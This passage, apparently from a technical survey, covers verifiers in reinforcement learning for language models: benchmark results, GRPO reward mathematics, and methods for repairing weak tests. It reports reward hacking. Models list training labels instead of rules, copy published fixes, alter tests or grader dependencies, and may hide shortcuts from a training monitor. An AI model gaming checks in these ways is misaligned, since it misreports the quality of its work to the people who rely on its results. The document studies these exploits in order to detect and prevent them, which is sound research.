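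A model can also exploit a weak check without touching the grader. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies the logic benchmark mentioned earlier, on which some models listed labels. The model sees descriptions of trains, some labelled eastbound and some westbound, and has to write a logical rule that explains the labels. Suppose train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A suitable rule is "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker runs the submitted rule on the same trains and compares the predicted labels with the given ones. The statement "train 0 goes east" also passes, although it explains nothing.

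Their remedy is to check the same output again after renaming the trains and cars. If train 0 becomes train A, the rule about red cars still gives the right labels, but the statement about train 0 no longer applies to anything. These are the results for the 250 hardest tasks:

| Model | Passes both checks | Passes only with the original names | Total accepted by the label checker |
|---|---|---|---|
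| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 1% |

The last column is the sum of the other two. Going by the label checker alone, GPT-5 nano, the smallest of the three GPT-5 models, would have ranked above GPT-5. Some outputs only listed the eastbound trains, while others put the names of individual cars into what looked like a general rule.

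GPT-5 mini produced more of these shortcuts when it reasoned more. Across 1,000 tasks, it produced none at low effort, 32 at medium effort and over 80 at high effort. It also found more valid rules at high effort.

Helff and colleagues conclude that only models trained with RLVR take the shortcut, since none of the models they class as trained without RLVR did. Their classification of OpenAI's models is a guess, because the company doesn't publish its training methods. RLVR doesn't always lead to the shortcut, since two Olmo 3 models trained with it never took the shortcut, although Olmo 3.1, which had more of the same training, did so 13 times. In a controlled experiment, a model trained against the label checker learned to take the shortcut, while an otherwise identical model trained with renamed objects did not.

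Renaming catches only shortcuts that depend on names. A model could instead describe each eastbound train in full, by the colour and length of every car, and join the descriptions with "or". This rule would still pass after renaming because the colours and lengths stay the same. Testing it on trains with new combinations of cars would probably expose the shortcut.

### Finding the solution or changing the grader

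In software tasks, a model may actively exploit the grader by copying the published fix, writing code that handles only the tests it can see, changing the tests, or changing the programs and libraries on which the grader relies. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) divides such behaviour into 54 kinds, including superficial changes that improve a measure of code quality without improving the code.

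Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped the original SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied the reference solution from the internet on 351 of the benchmark's tasks that it passed. With that source blocked, it still passed 237 of them, so about a third of the 351 passes had depended on copying.

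*ImpossibleBench* (2025) alters coding tasks so that no honest solution can pass, then measures how often models pass anyway. Any pass is evidence of cheating, so nobody has to judge borderline patches. Leading models of the time often cheated, and stronger ones generally cheated more. Models may behave differently on tasks they can solve honestly. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents in a July 2026 OpenAI evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scorer worked.

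Isolation prevents much of this. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, the agent can connect only to the model that runs it, and the project's history no longer contains the fix. The grader applies the submitted patch to a fresh copy of the environment, so changes the agent made elsewhere have no effect. The fresh copy is useful even when a model isn't trying to reach the grader. Some agents that couldn't download a library made an imitation of it, and their work passed in their own sandbox but failed in the fresh copy. Isolation can't detect an imitation inside the patch, so Dan and colleagues also inspect the patches.

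The Qwen Team had removed later fixes from project histories and cut network access for many training tasks, but some shortcuts remained. One of its models retrieved material that revealed the solution in 4.3% of its attempts, and 72% of those passed, compared with 60% of all attempts. It interfered with the grading setup in another 8.3%, but only 41% of those passed. The interference may not have worked, or the model may have done it mainly on tasks it was failing.

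The team then added a monitor that reads the record of each attempt during training and penalises suspicious behaviour. A reviewing agent regularly looks for new shortcuts, and the team adds recurring ones to the monitor's list. These are average results on three versions of SWE-bench:

| Result | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no flagged behaviour | 40.2% | 60.5% |
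| Passed, flagged behaviour | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The monitored model's pass rate was nearly eight points lower, but it solved far more tasks without a flagged shortcut. The team used the same monitor for training and measurement, so the 0.6% would not include any shortcuts the model had learned to hide from it. Language models are unreliable at detecting such shortcuts. In tests by Deshpande and colleagues, the best model available in January 2026 scored 63% when it could compare several attempts and 45% when it saw one at a time. These are macro F1 scores, which account for both missed exploits and false alarms. A model wrote the test records and people checked them, so exploits in real records may be easier or harder to detect.

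The Qwen Team argue from results like these that no fixed reward can remain effective as models improve, because every check only approximates what people want. That seems right for repairs to large programs, where nobody can write down every requirement. It's less convincing for tasks with a simple and complete criterion, such as factoring a number. Multiplying two proposed factors remains a good test however capable the model is, as long as the model cannot alter the checker.

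### How to repair a test suite

Developers can look for gaps in a verifier before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the verifier, or running it on many generated outputs to find wrong ones that it accepts. Another method is to damage the reference output in known ways, such as scaling numbers or shuffling rows, and check whether the grader still accepts it. Rajan did this for 40 scientific tasks and found five graders that accepted clearly wrong results. One checked only the number of rows in a table and its smallest value, so it gave full reward even when another column contained no valid numbers. An agent instructed to look for exploits had finished four of these five tasks and failed to exploit the grader in any of them.

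Once the developer has found a wrong patch that passes, the repair goes as follows:

1. State the requirement that the patch violates, and find where the task states or clearly implies it. If the task does neither, the patch may be a valid alternative. Either clarify the instructions or leave the tests alone.
2. Write a test for that requirement. Use inputs that follow from the task, and avoid names or messages that appear only in the gold patch.
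3. Apply the gold patch to a fresh copy of the environment and run the test. It must pass. A crash or a skipped test counts as a failure. If the test fails, rewrite it, unless the gold patch itself is wrong.
4. Apply the wrong patch to another fresh copy and run the test again. It must fail because the patch violates the requirement. Stop if any part of the patch does not apply, since an incomplete patch could fail for an unrelated reason.
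5. Run the test on other solutions known to be correct, preferably by people who have not seen the gold patch. If it rejects one, the test is too strict.
6. Add the test and run the whole suite on the gold patch. Then search for another wrong patch that passes, and repeat.
7. Publish the result as a new version and grade earlier submissions again.

For the faulty `sort_list` that drops repeated numbers, a test with the input [2, 1, 2] and the expected output [1, 2, 2] satisfies steps 3 and 4. If a model writes [1, 2] as the expected output, the correct function fails the test and the mistake shows up in step 3. Both functions pass a test with the input [3, 1], so step 4 shows that this test doesn't detect the fault.

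Careless tests are common. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block known exploits, and 65 of the 105 that ran properly (61.9%) failed on the gold patch. Some used a wrong import path, and one asserted the opposite of the function's documented behaviour. The tests covered only 11 tasks, and newer models may do better. Still, running each test on the gold patch takes little effort and catches these errors.

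Asking a model whether a test works is much less reliable than running the test. In Rajan's experiments, a model judge approved 92 tests, and execution could check 61 of those verdicts. Only 31 of the 61 tests passed on the gold patch and failed on the exploit. Another 14 failed on the gold patch, and 16 passed on both. In the run without the gold patch check, the judge labeled seven of eight exploitable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one of the repairs.

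With both checks in place, Rajan later produced working tests for 290 of 324 patches in the SWE-smith data that models had judged wrong. For the other 34, no test passed both checks. Even a test that passes both can reject correct solutions. If a test calls a helper function that exists only in the gold patch, it passes on the gold patch and fails on the wrong one, but it also fails on every correct patch without that function. OpenAI found this fault in the pylint task.

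## Using verdicts to select answers and to train models

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs for a hard task and 10 of them are correct. A test suite that accepts all 10 and rejects 95% of the 990 wrong ones still passes about 60 programs, so a developer who picks an accepted program at random has only a 17% chance of getting a correct one. If the suite accepted just 0.1% of the wrong programs, about 11 programs would pass and the chance would be 91%.

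### Why more samples do not help

As with lucky guesses at multiple-choice questions, drawing more samples adds wrong programs as fast as correct ones, so the first suite's share of correct programs stays at 17%. In general, if a share *p* of the samples is correct, and the verifier accepts a share *a* of the correct ones and *f* of the wrong ones, the odds that an accepted sample is correct are

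*p*/(1 − *p*) × *a*/*f*.

The number of samples does not appear in the formula. A better model raises the first factor, and a better verifier raises the second. Running the same tests again changes neither factor, because a deterministic test suite gives the same verdict each time.

Developers often sample outputs until one passes, up to some limit. In the example with 5% false positives, a limit of 10 samples gives a correct program 8% of the time, a wrong one 38% of the time and nothing 54% of the time. A limit of 100 gives a correct program 17% of the time and a wrong one 83% of the time. The higher limit therefore raises the chance of a correct program by 9 percentage points and the chance of a wrong one by 45. If a wrong program does harm, it may be better to stop early.

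*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) examines resampling with imperfect verifiers. *VerifiAgent* (2025) summarises its theoretical result as diminishing returns, especially when false positives dominate. Resampling looks more promising than this because the share of tasks with at least one correct sample keeps growing as the number of samples increases over several orders of magnitude.

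*Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) uses verifiers of different strengths to separate the quality of the candidates from the quality of the selection. The weakest verifier accepts everything, and others reject about 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs. In the example above, a verifier that rejected 75% of the wrong programs and accepted every correct one would still pass about 248 wrong programs alongside the 10 correct ones.

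### Verifiers that give a score

Some verifiers give each sample a score, and the developer keeps the sample with the highest one. The more samples there are, the higher the score a sample needs to be kept, so the verifier's performance at strict thresholds matters most. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the shares of correct and wrong samples that a verifier accepts at each threshold. According to Gupta and Joshi, *ROC-n-reroll* (2026), by Dorner and colleagues, shows theoretically that the accuracy a developer can reach by sampling more depends on the part of this curve near zero false positives, and that measurements with few samples cannot predict this accuracy.

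For example, suppose one sample in 100 is correct. At a loose threshold, verifiers A and B both accept 90% of correct samples, but A accepts 5% of wrong ones and B accepts 10%. About 15% of the samples A accepts are then correct, compared with 8% for B. At a strict threshold, both accept 20% of correct samples, but A accepts 1% of wrong ones and B only 0.01%. About 17% of the samples A accepts are then correct, compared with 95% for B. A developer who tested only the loose threshold would choose A, although B is much more accurate at the strict one. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) adds that the result also depends on how well the model's samples cover the good answers.

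*Proof-Carrying Cognition* gives a simple model of how much improvement is lost when a developer selects answers by a noisy score. It assumes that true quality and the verifier's score both follow a bell curve, with correlation ρ. Quality is then ρ times the score plus a part unrelated to the score. Picking the answer with the highest score does not improve the unrelated part, so the developer gets a share ρ of the improvement that a perfect verifier would give. With ρ = 0.5, the developer gets half the improvement, whatever the number of samples. Matching what a perfect verifier achieves with *N* samples takes roughly *N*^(1/ρ²) samples, or *N*⁴ here, although according to the paper this greatly overstates the number needed when *N* is small.

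In this model more samples always help a little, but in real selection they can also make the chosen answer worse. In the paper's toy experiment with arithmetic programs, described earlier, the quality of the learned verifier's selections peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell almost to the level of a random pick. With a larger set of possible programs, quality levelled off instead of falling.

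This can happen even when nobody is trying to fool the verifier. In the paper's tests with real language model judges, having a model write answers meant to persuade did not raise the judge's scores, but picking the highest-scoring answers from ordinary samples still produced a gap of 0.53 between judged and actual quality.

### Comparing the outputs in a group

In training, every verdict can affect the policy, not just the one on the selected output. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for R1. It takes the rewards of a group of *G* outputs for the same task and computes an advantage for each output,

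*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation + ε).

Here *r*ᵢ is the output's reward, the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If 8 of 16 outputs pass, each pass has an advantage of 1 and each failure has an advantage of −1. If only one passes, the mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the pass has an advantage of 3.87 and each failure has an advantage of −0.26. Training therefore reinforces a rare pass much more strongly than a common one, even if the rare pass is a false positive, because the formula uses only the verdicts.

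When all 16 outputs fail or all 16 pass, every advantage is zero, so the group gives no training signal. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards such groups.

With a success rate of *p*, the chance that a group contains a success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*G*, as in repeated sampling. For *p* = 0.001 and *G* = 16 this is about 1.6%, so even with a perfect verifier only about one group in 63 gives any signal. The last column of this table shows what happens if the verifier accepts every correct output and 1% of wrong ones:

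| Success rate | Groups of 16 with a correct output | Share of rewards that go to wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 91% |
| 1% | 15% | 50% |
| 5% | 56% | 16% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 1% |

In the first row, 100 of 100,000 samples are correct. The verifier rewards all 100 and about 999 of the 99,900 wrong ones, so 91% of the rewards go to wrong outputs. About 16% of groups contain a reward, ten times as many as with a perfect verifier. A developer who watched only the rewards might conclude that the task had become easier.

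### Making rewards less sparse

Larger groups are more likely to contain a correct output, but at a success rate of 0.1% a group needs 693 samples for an even chance of at least one. If the policy never produces a correct output, no group size is enough. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a mathematical model of GRPO that training can strengthen solutions the policy already finds occasionally but cannot create one that it never samples.

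The same model suggests that a policy learns fastest from tasks of medium difficulty. With a perfect verifier, the speed of learning is proportional to (*p*(1 − *p*))^1.5, which is highest at *p* = 0.5 and about 4,000 times lower at *p* = 0.001. Developers can therefore start with easier tasks and move on to harder ones as the policy improves. But if they select tasks with a pass rate near 50%, they will also keep impossible tasks with weak tests. If the policy never solves a task but the tests accept 40% of its wrong programs, the task has the same pass rate as one the policy solves 40% of the time.

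Another remedy is partial credit, such as a reward equal to the share of tests that a program passes. This separates a nearly correct program from one that crashes, but it also rewards programs that contain no part of a solution. If seven of ten tests for a prime-checking function use composite numbers, a function that always returns "not prime" gets 0.7. GRPO makes this worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which removes the difference between a small reward and a large one. If that function gets 0.7 and the other 15 programs in its group get 0, its advantage is 3.87, the same as if it had passed every test.

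A developer can also reward progress towards subgoals, for example by having a learned model score each step of the reasoning. Such models can reward the wording of a step more than its logic. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which rephrasing a policy's outputs removed 43% of the reward it had gained from such a model. In another study, a policy trained with step scores as its main reward fell from 71% to 31% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers avoided this drop by using step scores only when every output in a group had failed, so the learned model never overrode the verdict on a correct answer.

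### Random errors and Youden's index

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct. The verifier then makes mistakes equally often on every wrong output, whatever its wording or method. For errors of this kind, Rad and colleagues find that one number determines the direction of training. It is Youden's index,

*J* = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate.

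A correct output earns a reward with probability 1 minus the false negative rate, and a wrong output earns one with probability equal to the false positive rate. *J* is the first probability minus the second. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that decides by coin flip, and negative if wrong outputs are more likely than correct ones to earn a reward.

In their simplest model, with *w* as the share of the policy's outputs that are wrong, *w* changes at the rate

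−η × (*J*/σ) × *w*²(1 − *w*)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except *J* is positive. If *J* is positive, the share of wrong outputs falls. If *J* is zero it drifts, and if *J* is negative it grows.

This explains how a policy can learn even when 91% of the rewards are wrong. In that example *J* is 0.99. A correct output always earns a reward, while any particular kind of wrong output earns one only 1 time in 100. False rewards outnumber real ones only because wrong outputs are so common. They still raise σ from 0.032 to 0.104, which by the formula makes learning about 3.3 times slower than with a perfect verifier.

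Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping some of the verdicts. They ran each setting five times and measured accuracy on 594 other problems. The model solved about 12.8% of these before training.

| *J* | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
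| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results match the predicted direction. The theory also predicts that every policy with a positive *J* eventually reaches the same accuracy and that errors only delay it. The experiment cannot confirm this because it stopped after two passes through the training problems, when the policies trained on noisy verdicts were still behind. Many developers add a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point. With that penalty, the theory predicts that final accuracy depends on *J*.

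False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same *J*. Rad and colleagues connect this to their result for the late stage of training, but that result implies that a verifier without false negatives should do better, and here it did worse. The early stage explains the gap better. At a success rate of 12.8%, σ is 0.44 with a false positive rate of 70% and 0.19 with a false negative rate of 70%, so learning starts about 2.3 times faster with the false negatives. The formula gives the opposite result once most outputs are correct, so which kind of error is more harmful depends on the policy's success rate.

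### Correcting the updates

A developer who knows the error rates can compensate for random errors. Cai and colleagues derive two ways to do this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. The backward correction replaces each reward *r* with

(*r* − false positive rate) / *J*.

With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, *J* is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7, so an accepted output gets a reward of 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. A correct output passes 80% of the time, so its average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. A wrong output passes 10% of the time, and its average reward is 0. These averages equal the rewards a perfect verifier would have given.

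The correction has no effect if the developer applies it before GRPO computes the advantages, because it shifts and rescales every reward in the same way, and GRPO undoes this when it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values in place of the advantages. Dividing by *J* also makes the updates erratic when *J* is close to zero. With *J* = 0.05, for example, the correction multiplies every difference between rewards by 20.

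The forward correction needs only the false negative rate. It multiplies the update for an accepted output by that rate, here 0.2, and the update for a rejected output by the rate minus one, here −0.8. For correct outputs, these multipliers average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. For wrong outputs, they average 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −*J*. On average, then, only the updates for wrong outputs have an effect. They make wrong outputs less likely, and because the probabilities must add up to one, correct outputs become more likely.

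Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate during training from TinyV's verdicts on a random sample of the outputs the rules reject. The estimate assumes that every output the rules accept is correct and that TinyV makes no mistakes.

Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 in a test where the false negatives depended on an answer's format. With real verifiers, it added only 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rules alone. Nobody has tested either correction against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger.

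### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

In the earlier example, the policy solves a task once in 1,000 attempts, and the verifier accepts 1% of wrong outputs. If all the false positives come from one shortcut, which the policy takes in about 1% of its outputs and the verifier always accepts, *J* is still 0.99 at the start. But the shortcut earns a reward every time, as a correct solution does, and it is ten times as common. In the model by Rad and colleagues, when several kinds of solution always earn a reward, the one that is most common at the start eventually replaces the others, so here the policy would learn the shortcut.

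Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a perfect verifier, added one kind of error at a time, and trained a separate policy with each. These are the shares of new sums that the trained policies got right on a single attempt:

| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
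| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects outputs that contain a common LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

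Random errors did much less harm than false positives with a trigger. Egashira and colleagues describe the effect of random errors as a delay, but OLMo finished 13.5 points lower when the verifier rejected half of the correct answers. Random false negatives harmed OLMo more than random false positives did, as Rad and colleagues' formula would predict for a policy that gets most answers right.

When the verifier accepted answers within 10% of the correct value, nearly every output passed by about step 50. The advantages were then almost always zero, so learning stopped. A tolerance on only one side of the correct value did even more harm, although it accepted fewer wrong answers, probably because it taught the policy to guess consistently high or low. Comparing the two verifiers by their measured false positive rates would therefore have favored the more harmful one.

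The two trigger words had different effects because the policy behaved differently when it used them. It put "Certainly" at the start of an otherwise normal solution, but with "python" it wrote something that looked like code, followed by an invented result. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage, the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to outputs containing the trigger. It is positive if those outputs are correct more often than the others, and negative if less often.

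They then tried many three-word phrases as triggers. The phrase "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of OLMo's outputs before training and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. After training with it as a trigger, the policy repeated the instructions instead of answering and got 2% of the sums right. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of outputs. The policy never learned to use it and got 89% of the sums right. Frequent phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually stopped progress early without destroying the policy's ability.

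Whether a verifier's error harms training depends on the policy as well as the verifier. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so the false reward for writing it had no effect. The harm also depends on how consistently the verifier makes the error. When "python" earned the false reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the policy did not exploit the error.

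Models overcame false negatives more easily when the errors followed a pattern. When a verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to make the language detector misclassify its answers by repeating English words. Both then improved at the sums, although the verifier had at first rejected nearly every correct answer.

Occasionally using a perfect verifier also helped. Using it at every tenth step was enough to overcome most of the harm from "Certainly" and from the tolerance, but preventing collapse with "python" required using it at every second step. In most cases the policy still learned to include the trigger, but it also learned correct arithmetic.

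The experiment covers only one kind of arithmetic and errors that the researchers designed, although a 32-billion-parameter model gave similar results. Policies also learn to produce outputs that real graders wrongly accept. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against a language model judge that accepted phrases typical of the start of a solution. By the end, 94% of the policy's outputs were just "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs that the judge accepted.

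### Is an imperfect verifier good enough?

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about how much verifier errors matter. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from MBPP and evaluated it on 90 others. In their main experiment, they flipped every test result in a random share of groups, so that passes counted as failures and failures as passes. With up to 20% of groups flipped, the final score was within one percentage point of the score without errors. At 30% it was about two points lower, and at 40% or more it dropped substantially.

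The paper's claims are more cautious than its title. With 20% of groups flipped, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. A one-point difference is also smaller than the effect of a single problem on the score, since there are only 90 problems.

These errors are unusually mild. Flipping all the rewards in a group reverses every advantage in it, so with 20% of groups flipped, the average update is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the correct one and still has the right direction. Flipping also has no effect on a group in which every program fails every test, because all the rewards change together and the advantages stay at zero. If each program's reward instead flips independently with 10% probability, a group of eight failures contains at least one false reward 57% of the time.

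Plesner and colleagues found that separate errors did more harm than whole-group errors. At an error rate of 10%, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.891 when whole groups of results flipped together and to 0.864 when each program's results flipped separately. When a language model judged whether programs would pass the tests, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. The judge results come from single runs, but they suggest that a small judge is not good enough for this task.

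Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, conclude that wrong reference answers harm training. Earlier studies had reported that policies learned almost as well from entirely wrong reference answers as from correct ones, but Zhu and Kang found that many of those "wrong" answers were correct. After they rechecked the data and removed the correct answers, the policy trained on the remaining wrong ones did 8–10% worse on mathematics than one trained on correct references. On tasks that turn questions into database queries, real annotation errors lowered accuracy by 5–12%. Newer training algorithms did no better than basic GRPO.

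The type of error explains much of the conflict, as Gupta and Joshi argue. Plesner and colleagues chose new random errors each time the policy saw a problem, so no particular mistake was consistently rewarded. Zhu and Kang used a model's actual mistakes as the wrong references and kept them fixed throughout training. A policy prone to one of these mistakes was therefore rewarded whenever it made the mistake and not when it answered correctly. The forward correction failed on these references even with the true error rates, because it relies on errors being random.

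The amount of error matters too. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhu and Kang's policies lost 1.5 points on average when 10% of references were wrong and 9.8 points when all were. The 1.5-point loss is within Plesner and colleagues' confidence intervals, so their paper and Zhu and Kang's disagree less about small error rates than the titles suggest.

The loss of 9.8 points is hard to explain with *J*. If every reference is wrong, correct answers never earn a reward, so *J* cannot be positive on any problem and the simple theory predicts either no learning or collapse. The loss may have been smaller than the theory predicts because most of the wrong references came from nearly correct reasoning, so rewarding them also strengthened useful steps. The theory treats each problem separately, so it cannot represent this effect.

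### An experiment with ordinary weak tests

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), by Zhang, examines naturally occurring errors rather than artificially added ones. Zhang set the main predictions in advance, then compared training with MBPP's original tests, which miss some bugs, to training with a stronger set. Gupta and Joshi report that the weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20.

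The policies did not learn to exploit the gaps in the tests. The share of false positives stayed flat in two of the three model families and fell slightly in the third, even in longer runs of 800 steps. This fits the theory, because the weak tests still accepted correct programs far more often than wrong ones. It also suggests that the gaps had no common trigger. When one problem's tests omit an unusual input, a policy that exploits the gap learns little it can reuse on the next problem.

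Problems differed in ways the average doesn't show. Nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, and these were concentrated in problems that Zhang could identify in advance by sampling 16 programs per problem. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false positives. The result is reassuring for short functions with scattered gaps in their tests. It is little evidence about software tasks in which a policy can change the tests, because the same trick then works on every task.

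### When random rewards seem to work

Some models improve even when the reward contains no information. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its score on 500 MATH problems rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Random rewards have a *J* of zero, so the theory predicts no improvement. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

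Researchers disagree about what caused the gain. The original study attributes it to clipping, a limit on the size of each update that can strengthen habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code. Another study suggests that the model had seen the problems before. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, the model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. A third study found gains in some other model families and argues that the effect of clipping is too small to explain them.

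This matters for the other training results because many of them rely on the same models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and few use any model with more than 32 billion parameters. Model families also differ in how well they tolerate incorrect rewards. In one study, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.0% on MATH problems when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

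Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend testing more than one model family, using benchmarks newer than the models, and training an extra policy on random rewards for comparison. If that policy improves as much as the one trained with the verifier, the improvement is not evidence that the verifier works. They also recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, since a policy that has found a trigger will produce it far more often at the end.

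## Choosing and combining checks

Before anyone can measure a verifier's error rates, somebody has to choose the verifier. The choice depends mainly on the task, and six questions usually settle it:

1. What must be true of a correct output? Write this down before looking at any tools. If only a final value matters, a matching answer may be enough. If the task asks for an argument or a program, it isn't.
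2. Does a trusted reference exist? If it does, and correct answers have a short standard form, compare answers with it. If many different outputs are correct, write a checker for the properties they share.
3. Would a witness or a finite computation settle the claim? If so, use it. It needs no answer key and can be as conclusive as a proof, for the price of a short program.
4. Can somebody state the claim formally? This takes a library with the right definitions and a person who can read the finished statement. With both, use a proof assistant.
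5. What does each kind of error cost? A wrong dose that reaches a patient costs far more than a rejected correct one. In training, the most expensive errors are those the policy can learn to trigger.
6. How often does the model succeed? For 90% of accepted outputs to be correct, a verifier that accepts every correct output may accept up to 11% of wrong ones if the model is right half the time, but only 0.11% if it is right once in 100 attempts.

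If no reference, computation or formal statement is available, people have to judge the outputs.

| | Answer matching | Test suite | Witness or complete search | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a pass proves | The final answer equals the reference | The program met the checks on the inputs tried | The claim itself, if the checker is correct | The formal statement follows from the axioms |
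| Usual error | Rejects correct answers in unusual forms | Accepts wrong programs | Answers a misread question | Finds no proof of a true statement, or proves the wrong statement |
| Coverage | Problems with a short, known answer | Programs for which somebody has written tests | Claims with a checkable object or few cases | Claims that existing libraries can express |
| Reward sparsity | Usually low, partly because guesses pass | Moderate, higher for large programs | High when witnesses are rare | High for hard theorems |
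| Main cost | Supplying the answers | Writing good tests | Writing the checker, and computing time for a search | Formalising the claim and finding a proof |
| Taken on trust | The answer key and the matcher | The tests and the sandbox | The checker and its reading of the question | The statement, its definitions, the axioms and the kernel |

### A number, a bug fix and a theorem

The numerical problem "How many whole numbers from 0 to 999 have digits that add up to 10?" doesn't need an answer key in advance, because only the number matters and a program can try all 1,000 cases. The program prints 63. The main risk is misreading the question. For example, a program that covers only three-digit numbers prints 54. A person should therefore compare the program with the question once. After that, an exact integer comparison with 63 can grade any number of outputs.

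A complete search of the numbers below 10¹⁰⁰ is impossible, but a program that builds up the count one digit at a time needs only a few thousand additions. Checking that the program returns 63 for the 1,000-number version tests the method, but doesn't prove the larger answer.

For the bug fix, suppose a shop's software splits a bill evenly and loses a cent, charging three people 3.33 each for a bill of 10.00. A correct fix must return one share per person, make the shares add up to the bill, and keep them within a cent of each other. Anyone may pay the extra cent, so a test that expects the gold patch's 3.34, 3.33 and 3.33 would reject a correct fix that charges it to the last person. A checker for the three properties would accept both fixes. It can run the function on every bill up to 10.00 and every group of up to 20 people, which is 20,000 runs.

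The fix must also leave the rest of the shop's software working. Nobody has a complete specification of that software, so checking this still requires running the project's existing tests on a fresh copy. A formal proof could also show that the small function, on its own, is correct for every bill.

For the research theorem, suppose a model claims that at most 593 equal balls can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. There is no reference answer, and the claim covers infinitely many arrangements. It is worth searching for an arrangement of 594 balls, which would refute the claim, but only a formal proof could establish it, because a failed search would not rule out such an arrangement.

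The statement is short: among any 594 points on a sphere of radius 1 in 11 dimensions, two are less than 1 apart. Mathlib already has the geometry needed to write it, but a translator could forget to require that the two points have different labels. The theorem would then be trivial, because every point is at distance 0 from itself. The statement is also a poor training task unless somebody breaks it into easier lemmas, because the model will rarely find a proof.

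### What happens when two checks must agree

Suppose a test suite accepts 5% of wrong programs and a model grader accepts 10%. If their errors are independent, requiring both to pass lets through only 0.5% of wrong programs. If the grader accepts every wrong program that passes the tests, 5% still get through, the same as with the tests alone. Requiring both also rejects more correct programs. If the tests accept 95% of correct programs and the grader accepts 80%, the two together accept 76%, again assuming independent errors. Accepting an output when either check passes, as the hybrid answer graders do, accepts more correct outputs but also more wrong ones.

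A second check is most useful when it relies on different information from the first. A proof and a vote work well together, for example, because a wrong answer's popularity doesn't make it easier to prove, as long as the formal statement is right.

### Votes that need a proof

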